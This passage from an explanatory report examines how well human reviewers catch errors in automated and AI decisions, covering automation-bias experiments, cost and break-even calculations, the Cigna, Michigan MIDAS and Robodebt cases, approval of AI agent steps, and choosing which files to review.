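The warning made no visible difference. The professionals followed both systems equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice. Yet the advice still changed whom they chose, so ignoring much of a system's advice evidently doesn't protect a reviewer from its bias. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared among those given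 the fair AI, and those given the generic AI favoured men instead.

An American experiment found much closer agreement with the machine. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 résumé-screening decisions by 528 people recruited online. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers made these four equally qualified. The fifth had the wrong background for the job and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

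For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice picked more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. With milder bias, modelled on real language models, participants' choices closely matched the AI's. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

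But no participant in Wilson and colleagues' experiment accepted an obviously wrong recommendation. All four main candidates were suitable, so any choice among them was defensible. The discrimination only shows up across many decisions, so a recruiter who checks one application at a time can't see it, however careful they are. Someone also has to compare the selection rates.

### Why reviewers miss errors

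Reviewers miss errors for several different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

The best-known problem is deference to the machine, or automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that showed how strong it can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

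London police officers similarly overestimated the accuracy of a live facial recognition system. According to Green, they judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Reviewers can also defer to their employer. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

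Deferring to software looks sensible when it rarely errs. In an invented example, a loan officer is right about 90% of files and the software about 98%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the officer is right only about 16% of the time. If the software were right about 80% of files, the officer would be right in 69% of disagreements. So it is reasonable for an officer to learn to doubt her own objections to a very good system. To overrule it usefully, she needs specific evidence, such as a payslip that contradicts the income on file.

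Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors, and they get little practice at recognising them. The lung AI was wrong about once in 44 readings, while the mammogram suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's experiment were wrong in 12 of 40. Neither study varied the error rate, so we can't tell from them how much vigilance drops as errors become rarer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as AI output. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable attitude towards AI, so effort and deference can combine to leave more errors uncorrected.

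Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. The groups had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. These design workshops didn't measure how many errors participants found, but they do suggest that boredom sets in early, which is a problem for loan officers who review decisions all day.

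Anchoring is subtler, because it affects reviewers who do form their own opinion. They start from the machine's number and don't move far enough away from it. Researchers measure this with the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10%, the software estimates 30%, and the officer settles on 20%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

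In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside them. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier judgment did. Going roughly halfway is sensible when two estimates are independent and about equally good, and the AI did improve the experts' overall performance. But it works badly when the AI's estimate is grossly wrong. If software reads the credit file of someone with the same name and puts a safe applicant's risk of default at 90%, a loan officer who goes halfway between that figure and their own low estimate will still refuse the loan.

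The experts also turned some correct judgments into wrong ones after seeing bad advice, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

Language models can also give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. In 48 decisions in the dermatology study, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited passages supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the physicians had read the passages and considered whether they supported the answer, as a careful reviewer should, and many were misled anyway.

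Doing further research doesn't always help reviewers either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let people look up a language model's claims online. Participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The model's fluent prose may be a cause, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

### What the experiments leave out

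Laboratory tasks may make reviewers look worse than they are at work. A loan officer can phone the applicant, ask a colleague or request another document, which a participant in an experiment usually can't do. Participants also have little time to learn what an AI is bad at, whereas an officer who has used the same scoring system for three years may know that it works badly for self-employed applicants. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice, and never learned which of their answers were right.

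De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) give some support to this more hopeful view. They studied child welfare staff who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible child abuse and neglect in a Pennsylvania county. Green acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The staff were doing their normal job and presumably had information about the families that the score did not reflect. Their success shows that professionals can override a wrong score, but not that they usually will.

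Other features of experiments also make reviewers look better than they would at work. Participants often know that someone is studying their judgment. They have no quota, unlike the staff who processed Robodebt notices, and they don't risk a reprimand for overruling a system that turns out to be right. The task ends before they tire of it. Errors are also frequent, at least in experiments like the mammogram one.

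Who takes part and what they are asked to decide also matter. Wilson and colleagues' participants were not professional recruiters, though many had some experience of hiring. The Joint Research Centre recruited professionals, who found its set-up relevant to their work but questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the way the AI presented its recommendations. Experimenters also need a correct answer to score against, so they can't measure how well people handle decisions without one, where human judgment is often supposed to matter most.

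For these reasons, the exact percentages are a poor forecast for a particular office. The direction of the errors is better established. Doctors, pathologists, recruiters, bankers and students all shifted towards a machine's advice when it was wrong or biased, even in the experiment where participants mostly ignored the advice.

### Do the remedies work?

A remedy has to help reviewers catch more of the machine's errors without leading them to override so many correct decisions that the gain disappears. Many studies measure only "over-reliance", how often people accept wrong advice, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

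If reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the machine's output, the output can't anchor that answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says research on AI-assisted decisions has found that this reduces over-reliance. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) similarly reports that physicians accepted wrong suggestions particularly when the AI's output came early.

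But answering first can also make people stubborn. In the dermatology study, 61 of the physicians' 67 false overrides were cases where a physician started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the assistant's right one. Every physician answered before seeing the assistant's answer, so the study can't show whether that order helped overall.

The physicians' first answers were more useful than their final ones for finding the assistant's errors. Of the 92 decisions where the assistant was wrong, the physicians were right in 48 at first and in 31 after revision. An organisation could therefore record the first judgment and send each disagreement with the machine to a second person. In the dermatology study, at least 219 of the 736 decisions would have needed a second reading, and the second reader would have had to work out whether the physician or the assistant was right. A written first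 judgment would also help a business in Colorado rebut the presumption that the software influenced the decision.

The two large analyses of whether AI explanations help people seem to disagree. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026, they found that people with AI gained more over people alone when the AI's advice came with an explanation. People could have gained more by accepting more right advice, without catching any more wrong advice. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* cites, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

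Explanations seem to help when they make the output easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. If the bank's software shows that it took a monthly income of €1,400 from a particular payslip, an officer can open the payslip and check the figure. If the software gives only a paragraph about "insufficient repayment capacity", the officer has no document to check it against.

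Recchia and colleagues tried another approach with 192 participants and a model that was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. They caught more of the model's errors than the other participants did, but they were no more accurate overall, presumably because they gave fewer correct answers on the questions the model got right.

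Explanations may become useful when reviewers also get feedback afterwards on which decisions were right. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, people given explanations without feedback performed clearly worse with AI than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). People given both performed better (*g* = 0.30), though the range of uncertainty included zero. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback, and none compared people with and without it, so the difference may have another cause. The reanalysis also measured overall performance, which doesn't separate catching the machine's errors from wrongly overriding its correct decisions.

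Lenders would struggle to give officers feedback on refusals, because they never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An officer could wrongly confirm refusals for years without hearing of a mistake. The lender could have a second officer decide a sample of refused files afresh and discuss any differences with the first, although the second officer may also be wrong.

**Training.** Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Wilson and colleagues gave some participants a test of unconscious racial associations before they screened résumés. Choices that went against the usual stereotypes rose by about 13%, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant. No candidate was the correct choice, so the study didn't measure whether participants caught the system's errors or overrode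 correct recommendations.

The content of the training may matter more than the amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. In Dratsch's experiment, participants first saw ten correct suggestions, and their accuracy then fell severely. A vendor's demonstration in which every output is right could have a similar effect. It would probably be better for new reviewers to practise on files that include wrong outputs, and right ones that look suspicious, though the experiments here didn't test that.

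The evidence for limiting how many files a person reviews is mostly indirect. Rosbach and colleagues put pathologists under time pressure for half the images, and the pathologists relied more on the AI for those images. They didn't abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did abandon one, their estimates were further from the truth. The time pressure applied to single images, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone reviews 40 files a day instead of 200. A cap also can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. More time might have helped some of the dermatology physicians who gave up a right answer, but probably not many of the 44 who didn't know it.

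An organisation can test its reviewers as the experimenters did, by slipping files with known wrong outputs into the queue. It also needs to plant unusual files with correct outputs, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting anything odd. And it has to make sure that no planted decision reaches a real applicant.

Small tests give only rough estimates. If an officer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 27% to 73%. If the officer catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A bank would therefore do better to pool results across a team than to rank officers on a handful of files. Planting errors measures detection directly. It might also improve detection, because reviewers would see errors more often, but this is conjecture, and the added suspicion could lead them to override more correct decisions.

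**Monitoring override rates.** Counting how often reviewers change an outcome is easy, and a rate near zero is a good reason to look closer, unless the software is extremely accurate. A higher rate is much harder to interpret. The dermatology physicians' final answers differed from the assistant's in at least 98 of the 736 decisions (13%), and the physicians were right in only 31 of those 98. A manager who saw only the override rate might mistake it for healthy independence, and physicians given a target for more overrides could meet it by making more mistakes.

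## How much staff time does it take to review everything?

An organisation can work out what its reviewers' time achieves if it knows how many errors they catch and how many right decisions they overturn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year. The software refuses 20,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly, and all 80,000 approvals are right. A reviewer costs $40 an hour and spends 12 minutes on each file. Reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions and mistakenly override 1% of the right ones.

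Reviewing every decision takes 20,000 hours and costs $800,000. If one full-time reviewer can spend 1,600 hours a year on files, the agency needs twelve or thirteen of them. They correct 1,000 of the 2,000 errors, but they also wrongly change 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions, which adds 980 new errors. The agency therefore ends the year with 1,980 wrong decisions instead of 2,000.

That sounds reasonable at $800 for each error corrected, but not at $40,000 for each error by which the total fell. Reviewers made 800 of the 980 new errors by refusing files the software had approved, and none of those approvals had been wrong. Wrongful refusals fell only from 2,000 to 1,800, and the agency now has 180 wrongful approvals, up from none.

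### The break-even error rate

Let p be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. Review corrects d × p of all decisions and spoils f × (1 − p) of them. It reduces the number of errors only if

d × p > f × (1 − p)

which rearranges to

p > f ÷ (d + f)

With a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 1%, the break-even error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 1.96%. The gain is so small because the agency's software is wrong 2% of the time, which is only slightly above that rate.

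Universal review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the software improves. If the developer cut the software's errors from 2,000 a year to 1,000, the same reviewers would correct 500 of them and create 990, so the agency would pay $800,000 to add 490 errors. To break even, the reviewers would have to halve their false override rate to about 0.5%. If the software were wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, they could wrongly override no more than about one in 2,000 correct decisions, which would be very hard for anyone who reads files all day.

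A false override rate of 1% is also optimistic. The dermatology physicians overrode about 10% of their AI assistant's right answers and caught about a third of its errors. Their break-even error rate is therefore about 24%, almost twice the assistant's actual error rate.

The formula weights all errors equally, but an agency may not. If correcting one of the software's errors is worth ten times as much as avoiding a false override, the break-even rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. That weighting makes sense when the software wrongly cuts off someone's income and the usual false override is a small overpayment. It doesn't suit this example, because most of the false overrides also cut off someone's income. The formula also leaves out other purposes that review can serve, such as giving people a hearing.

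### More minutes, fewer minutes

Total staff time rises in proportion to the time spent on each file. Reviewers probably also catch more errors when they spend longer on a file, though not proportionally more. The table's pairings of review time with detection rate are guesses, and it assumes a false override rate of 1% throughout.

| Minutes per file | Detection rate | Hours | Cost | Errors corrected | Errors created | Change in total errors |
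|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3,333 | $133,000 | 200 | 980 | +780 |
| 6 | 30% | 10,000 | $400,000 | 600 | 980 | +380 |
| 12 | 50% | 20,000 | $800,000 | 1,000 | 980 | −20 |
| 30 | 80% | 50,000 | $2,000,000 | 1,600 | 980 | −620 |

On these assumptions, moderately careful review is poor value. Spending 12 minutes on each decision costs $800,000 and removes 20 errors, or $40,000 per error. Increasing the time to 30 minutes costs another $1.2 million and removes another 600 errors, or $2,000 per error.

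The top rows probably make hurried reviewers look worse than they are, because agreeing with the software is usually quickest. Someone who clicks "confirm" on every file neither corrects errors nor adds new ones, so the agency loses only the wages. The break-even rate depends on the ratio of detection to false overrides, so it stays the same if haste lowers both by the same proportion.

An agency also can't choose the bottom row unless it has enough staff. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. With five reviewers, the agency has 8,000 hours for work that needs 20,000. It can leave 60,000 files unread or give every file less than five minutes.

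Patent offices offer some evidence of how having less time affects review. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. In reviews of benefit refusals, hurry instead harms applicants by leaving them without money.

Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the workload either, since organisations tend to use good software more. If the agency's error rate halves to 1% while its decisions triple to 300,000, reviewers who still catch half the errors will miss 1,500 a year instead of 1,000. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, a doubled staff will keep up for only 2.6 years. That growth rate is an assumption, and Naito's argument concerns places where anybody can submit as much as they like. A benefits agency's caseload is more stable,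 but an employer's may not be, because applicants can now use AI to write to a hundred companies in an evening.

Clyde slightly overstates the case in arguing that an organisation with enough people to review decisions faithfully wouldn't need automation, because those people could make the decisions themselves. A claim might take 45 minutes to decide from scratch and 12 to check if the software has already collected the income records and set out its calculation. But the reviewer saves those 33 minutes by trusting part of the software's work, and errors in that part will usually go uncorrected.

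### 1.2 seconds a claim

In many American states, a company doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told the news organisation ProPublica, which investigated the insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum, that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply medical expertise.

Cigna used an algorithm called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to check each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses Cigna would cover it for. The algorithm sent mismatches to a medical director to deny. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took ten seconds.

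According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 12 minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 60,000 hours. One director denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. It declined to answer further questions.

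Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that making doctors review each one would mean hiring many more medical directors. A doctor who reads the file adds little when the list is right, but a list can't anticipate every patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

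ProPublica's figures cover the number and speed of the denials but not how many were wrong, and one patient's success is little evidence of the error rate. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a certain nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a medical director both look at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Real review would therefore have cost more than the denials saved. Cigna had previously paid for the test without looking at the file, so denying it made financial sense only because the doctors didn't review the claims.

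Muney was certain that the system had saved billions of dollars, but its legal cost is not yet known. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members brought a class action in California, alleging that the company broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim.

California has since passed Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers use AI in these reviews, but only a licensed clinician can deny a claim on grounds of medical necessity, and the clinician has to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. In effect, the law requires human review of every such denial but still lets software approve claims by itself.

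Little public evidence seems to exist so far on whether the new law has reduced wrongful denials. The Cigna case gives some reason for doubt, because many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were spending 1.2 seconds on each one. The new law is more explicit about what the clinician must consider, but it sets no minimum time. Its effect will depend largely on whether regulators ask insurers for logs of which files their clinicians opened and for how long. A useful test would be whether independent reviewers overturn a smaller share of denials than before 2025.

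### Nobody at all

Cigna at least had a doctor sign each denial, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency let its MIDAS software decide most fraud cases on its own. The state later acknowledged failing to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

The well-known 93% error rate for these computer-only findings comes from an early stage of the state's re-examination, and the final rate was somewhat lower. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a statement by the agency, covers 62,784 findings that people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MIDAS had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that MIDAS had referred to an investigator.

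Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most reversals, the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Intent is very hard to infer from wage records, which is a good reason to have someone phone the claimant.

The 44% is more puzzling, because someone was supposed to be checking those cases. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an earlier statement, explains much of it. By then, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings that staff had some part in. In 72% of these, it had spread a person's wages evenly over the quarter, so the person seemed to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and got new information.

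An investigator who followed the agency's method would have confirmed such a finding no matter how long they spent on it. More time would have helped only if the investigator used it to call the claimant or get weekly pay records from the employer. But anyone who did this for a few dozen files would probably have discovered the fault in the method, and with it thousands of wrong findings.

The agency stopped issuing computer-only findings in August 2015. It later began refunding more than $20.8 million, and the state paid a further $20 million to settle a class action by about 3,000 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt. Three hours of an investigator's time on each of the 40,195 computer-only cases would have cost about $4.8 million at the example's rate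 of $40 an hour.

### Forty-three years of files

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging error on a much larger scale. Before the scheme, the welfare department compared tax records with what people on benefits had declared, and its officers investigated the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to involve a large overpayment. According to the official inquiry's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), an officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information.

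Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The department therefore took its officers out of the process as far as it could. It wrote to recipients telling them to explain the discrepancy online, and deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letter. If someone didn't answer, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the system divided their income evenly across the period and calculated a debt.

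Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and received benefits until June. Her income averaged over the 26 fortnights of the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 as her income for each fortnight when she earned nothing, and bill her for the benefits.

From September 2016, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. Its officers used to review that many files in a year. In trials the year before, only about 40% of people had contacted the department. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online process had debts based on averaging.

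AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this online phase. The EDPS's account of staff validating notices under pressure from volume targets therefore doesn't fit this phase, but it may describe others, since the scheme ran in several versions over four years.

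Robodebt has no error rate comparable to Michigan's, because nobody worked out what each person owed. But the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in such debts from about 433,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action, and collected about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

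The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include all A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, more than half of which the government had never collected. The refunds, two settlements, legal costs and administration come to about A$1.4 billion. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. These figures exclude the harm to the people who received the letters. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) reports that the inquiry found the scheme caused multiple suicides.

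The inquiry's overview suggests that the department didn't need enough officers to review all 866,857 files. The 20,000 files that officers had already examined for each year had probably yielded most of the money, so the department could have left many of the others alone. Although the absence of officers was central to the failure, none of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would require a person to check every automated decision. The commission asked for a clear path to review, plain public explanations, algorithms open to expert scrutiny, and a body to audit such systems.

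### What a proper review costs

The $8 review in the worked example is cheap. When a professional has to read a file, a review probably costs closer to a few hundred dollars, the figure former Cigna executives gave for an ordinary denial. At $300 each, reviewing 100,000 decisions would cost $30 million.

The Robodebt settlement provides a court-supervised cost estimate for similar work, in which a law firm must assess about 125,000 registered claims and calculate the payments. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records an estimate of A$56.9 million, or about A$455 per claimant. That includes general administration, and some claimants will choose a fixed payment over an individual assessment, so each individual assessment presumably costs more than the average. These assessments are also slow, and payments based on them are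 expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Businesses have raised the question of staff capacity in Colorado, where people will be able to request human review after an adverse outcome. CCIA, the technology trade association, told the attorney general in July 2026 that a broad reading of the law would cover shift assignments and schedule changes, each of which would then require a notice and a right to request review within a 30-day period. CCIA argued that staff would have to spend time on trivial cases, leaving less for people who had lost a job or been turned down for one. It wanted the rules to account for the cost of a review relative to the value of the decision, and to confirm that businesses need not offer "unlimited de novo human review", meaning a fresh look at the whole case every time.

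The letter comes from an industry lobbying for lighter duties, and it contains no estimate of hours, dollars or requests. Its point about trivial cases is still fair, because time spent reviewing shift swaps can't be spent reviewing dismissals. The objection is weaker for serious decisions, because Colorado's law requires review only for people who ask. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% of the 20,000 people refused in the worked example asked for a review, the agency would need 200 hours at 12 minutes each, rather than 20,000 hours.

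### Approving an AI agent's every step

AI agents raise the same problem in work that used to involve a single decision. An agent is a system in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain that the software around the model can include approval checkpoints, where the agent waits for a person's permission. One failure that concerns them is "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene".

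Suppose an insurer's automated agent handles 100,000 claims a year and takes 20 steps on each, such as opening the policy, requesting a medical record, writing to a clinic and entering a decision. If a person has to approve every step, that means two million approvals a year, which take more than 8,300 hours at 15 seconds each. Each claim gets five minutes of review, but it is split into 20 separate checks, and a series of steps that each look reasonable can still end in a wrongful denial.

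Perhaps only one request in 10,000 will be harmful, but review can still be worthwhile. Blocking a harmless step delays the insurer by a minute or so, while allowing a harmful one might delete a patient's records. If the second error is 1,000 times as bad, a reviewer with the example's 50% detection rate and 1% false override rate is worth having even when only one request in 50,000 is harmful. Under the unweighted break-even formula, which treats the errors as equally bad, review would not be worthwhile at either rate.

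That calculation holds only if the reviewer is still paying attention. After several hundred approvals in a day, many people will click "approve" by habit, which is known as approval fatigue. They then let nearly every step through, harmful or not. The insurer still pays for the 8,300 hours, and its managers may believe they have a safeguard.

Automatic checks can take over part of the work. Reid and colleagues note that agents do well at programming because other software can test the results, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's assessment. Insurance claims involve both kinds of work. A program can confirm that a letter has the right address, but not that the refusal inside it is fair. The insurer could have a second AI model screen the steps and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Naito objects that someone must then verify the second model too. This is a serious problem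 if nobody knows how often that model is wrong, but the insurer can find out by having people check a sample of the steps it let through.

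## How can an organisation choose which decisions people review?

In the worked example, a benefits agency pays $800,000 a year for people to read all 100,000 of its automated decisions and has only 20 fewer errors as a result. It would do better to read fewer files and choose them well. It could choose files by what is at stake, by outcome, by how uncertain the software's result is or by the results of a second program. It could also choose files at random, and it will probably need to combine some of these methods.

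### When is a file worth reading?

A review is worth paying for if

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c

where

- p is the chance that the automated decision is wrong;
- d is the reviewer's detection rate;
- f is the reviewer's false override rate;
- L is the loss from a wrong decision, in dollars;
- c is the cost of the review.

The first term is the average loss the reviewer prevents, and the second is the loss the reviewer causes. If reviews were free, this would be the break-even formula again.

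In the example, c is $8, d is 50% and f is 1%. Across all decisions p is 2%, so a review pays for itself only if a wrong decision does at least $40,000 of harm. Among the refusals p is 10%, and the figure drops to about $195. Solving for p gives a threshold:

p > (c ÷ L + f) ÷ (d + f)

If a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm, the agency should read any file with a chance of error above about 3.5%.

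L is the hardest number to set. The claimant bears the loss from a wrongful refusal, so an agency that counted only its own money would set L near zero and review no refusals. When reviewers wrongly overturn a refusal, they approve a claim that should have been refused. An agency that considers this less serious than a wrongful refusal can use a smaller L in the second term.

### Sorting by stakes or by outcome

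To sort by stakes, the agency estimates L for each type of decision and reviews the types with the largest L. Suppose 10% of its refusals are wrong, both for a $60 heating payment and for a disability benefit worth $9,000 a year. Reviewing a refused heating payment prevents about $2.46 of harm on average, less than the $8 the review costs, while reviewing a refused disability claim prevents about $369.

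Choosing decisions by the size of the payment needs no model, and staff can set the rule before the first claim arrives. But it leaves small decisions unreviewed, and one fault repeated across thousands of them can do a lot of damage. Payment size is also a poor guide to harm, because sixty dollars matters much more to someone with no savings than to someone with plenty.

An organisation that sorts decisions by outcome usually has people review the refusals but not the approvals. Reviewing the refusals costs the agency $160,000. Its reviewers correct 1,000 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals and create 180 new errors by overturning 1% of the 18,000 correct ones. California's law on health insurance denials also selects decisions for review by outcome.

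The method does so well here partly because the example assumes that all 80,000 approvals are right. In a real agency some would be wrong, and nobody would find them because reviewers see only refusals. Reviewers would also miss approvals for too little money, unless the agency treated a partial award as a refusal of the rest. Any change they make turns a refusal into an approval, even when the refusal was right, which would worry a lender more than a claimant.

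### Sorting by the system's uncertainty

Software that refuses a claim usually scores it first. If the score is close to the cut-off, a small change in the data would have reversed the outcome. The agency can rank its refusals by how close they were to the cut-off and review the closest 5,000. The table assumes that these contain 60% of the errors, and compares them with 5,000 refusals picked at random.

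| What people read | Cost | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong decisions left | What nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $800,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,980 | Nothing |
| All 20,000 refusals | $160,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 1,180 | 80,000 approvals |
| The 5,000 most doubtful refusals | $40,000 | 600 | 38 | 1,438 | The approvals and 15,000 refusals, 800 of them wrong |
| 5,000 random refusals | $40,000 | 250 | 45 | 1,795 | The approvals and 15,000 refusals, 1,500 of them wrong |

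The doubtful refusals are the best place to start, because reviewing them costs about $71 for each error removed, after subtracting the new errors reviewers make. Reading the other 15,000 refusals would cost another $120,000, correct 400 errors and create 142, so each net error removed would cost about $465. If a wrongful refusal does more than $465 of harm, the agency should read all the refusals, provided it has the staff.

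Engineers call this method selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. "Reject" here means handing the case over, not turning down the applicant. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites Chow's work from 1970 on the trade-off between making errors and handing cases over.

To rank files, the software only needs to put them in roughly the right order. To use the formula, the agency also needs the software's probabilities to be calibrated, which means that about 10% of the decisions given a 10% chance of error are wrong. Suppose the software gives a 1% chance of error to files where the true rate is 5%, and 2% to files where it is 20%. The worse files still come first, but both stated figures are below the 3.5% threshold, so an agency that trusted them would read neither group. The agency can check calibration by having people carefully re-decide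 a few hundred old files from each score band.

A system's accuracy doesn't show how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold were to go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. For system and clinician together to reach 76% accuracy, 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases needed review, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Some systems also left little choice of threshold because they used very few confidence levels, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used five.

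No clinicians took part in the study, though. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the referred cases right, which seems optimistic given the experiments on reviewers. Their method of choosing each threshold on half the cases and testing it on the other half is still worth copying, because a threshold tends to perform better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

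A person can't always resolve a doubtful case. In the dermatology study, most of the errors physicians missed were on questions they had already got wrong on their own. "Learning to defer" tries to take this into account. According to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a choice, for each case, between the model's answer and a human expert's. Unlike plain abstention, the method usually includes an explicit model of how well the expert performs (*The Confidence Gate Theorem*, 2026).

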